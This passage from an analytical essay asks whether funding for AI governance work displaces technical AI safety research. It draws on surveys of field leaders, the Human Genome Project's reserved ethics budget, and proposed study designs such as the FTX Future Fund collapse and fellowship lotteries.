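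Survey respondents with policy experience gave similar answers to those with technical experience. If that holds beyond these 50 people, professional loyalty may explain less of the disagreement about the budget than it seems to in public arguments.

A survey in February 2026, taken before the summit on existential risk, found much stronger support for governance. The 58 attendees who answered could each choose up to three sub-fields as the most important ones to give significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15 percent. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites this result in arguing that extra effort does more good in advocacy and engagement than in research.

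The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers had invited leaders in the field, many of whom are not technical researchers, and some had already read memos arguing for particular priorities. One critic guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30 percent of serious thinking about these risks. The same critic noticed that another question, about which risks should receive more resources, was ambiguous. Some people probably assumed the total could grow, and others that it was fixed. Respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2. Even if they all assumed a fixed total, that average shows little support for large cuts in alignment research.

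### The genome project's reserved share

In 1988 James Watson, who was about to lead the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that it would set aside part of its budget for the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. The NIH reserved 3 percent at first and later 5 percent. The Department of Energy, which ran the other part of the American project, reserved 3 percent. The whole project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, so this work cost between $81 million and $135 million.

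If all of that money would otherwise have paid for sequencing, and progress was proportional to spending, spending it elsewhere could have delayed a 13-year project by at most about eight months. The project finished in 2003, two years early and under budget. This makes serious harm to the science unlikely but doesn't rule out some harm, because sequencing machines had improved quickly and a private competitor had pushed the public teams to hurry.

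The reserved share may even have protected the science budget. Watson wanted to answer fears that the project would revive eugenics, and Congress might have given it less money if he had ignored them, though nobody can say how much less. The official evaluations focused on the quality and usefulness of the ethics work and didn't measure how much sequencing the same money would have bought.

In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives complained that the programme had no adequate way of turning its research into policy. A 1996 review for the two agencies valued the research but thought the group overseeing it had too many different tasks, and recommended that policy advice come from a higher level of government. The programme did have some effect on policy. Its task force on genetic testing led to a national advisory committee, and its work on insurance contributed to the campaign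 against genetic discrimination. Congress did not pass a broad law against such discrimination until 2008, 18 years after the programme began.

The genome project is good evidence that reserving a small share of a large scientific project's budget need not seriously harm the science. It is much weaker evidence about a field in which nearly half the staff work on governance. The reserved money also went mostly to lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, few of whom could have worked on sequencing, so the project diverted money from the science but hardly any scientists.

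### How to measure displacement

Better evidence would come from a sudden change in governance funding or staffing unrelated to the prospects of technical research. The end of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that depended on the wealth of a cryptocurrency exchange, comes close. The exchange collapsed in November 2022. Between February and August of that year, the fund had given AI safety $18.7 million in named grants, and perhaps $32 million in all. Some recipients had to return money.

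Researchers could compare technical groups that lost this funding with similar groups that had never received it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both published ten papers a year before the loss, and that afterwards the first group published eight and the second twelve. The loss would then have reduced the first group's output by about four papers a year. This would show how much technical research depends on grants, but not whether governance work displaces it. To measure that, researchers could study the other donors, who had to decide whom to rescue when the fund disappeared. If donors who rescued governance groups then gave less to technical research than similar donors who rescued nobody, the difference would be an estimate of displacement.

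The study would be difficult to do well because few donors were large enough to matter, and they talked to one another. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, which changed the demand for both kinds of work.

Researchers could learn more about staff time from the closing of Coefficient's governance call. They could compare how long the foundation took to decide on technical grants before and after January 2026, using its biosecurity grants as a control because the foundation was speeding up all its decisions. If the average decision time fell from 60 days to 40 for technical grants and from 60 to 50 for biosecurity grants, about 10 days of the improvement might be due to the closed call. A small difference would be hard to interpret, though, because most of the freed staff seem to have kept working on governance.

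Career choices are easier to study. A governance fellowship could track applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar. Suppose that after three years, 10 of every 100 accepted applicants do technical safety research, compared with 25 of every 100 rejected applicants. The fellowship would then be diverting about 15 people from technical research for every 100 places. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison fairer. The main expense would be keeping in touch with the rejected applicants.
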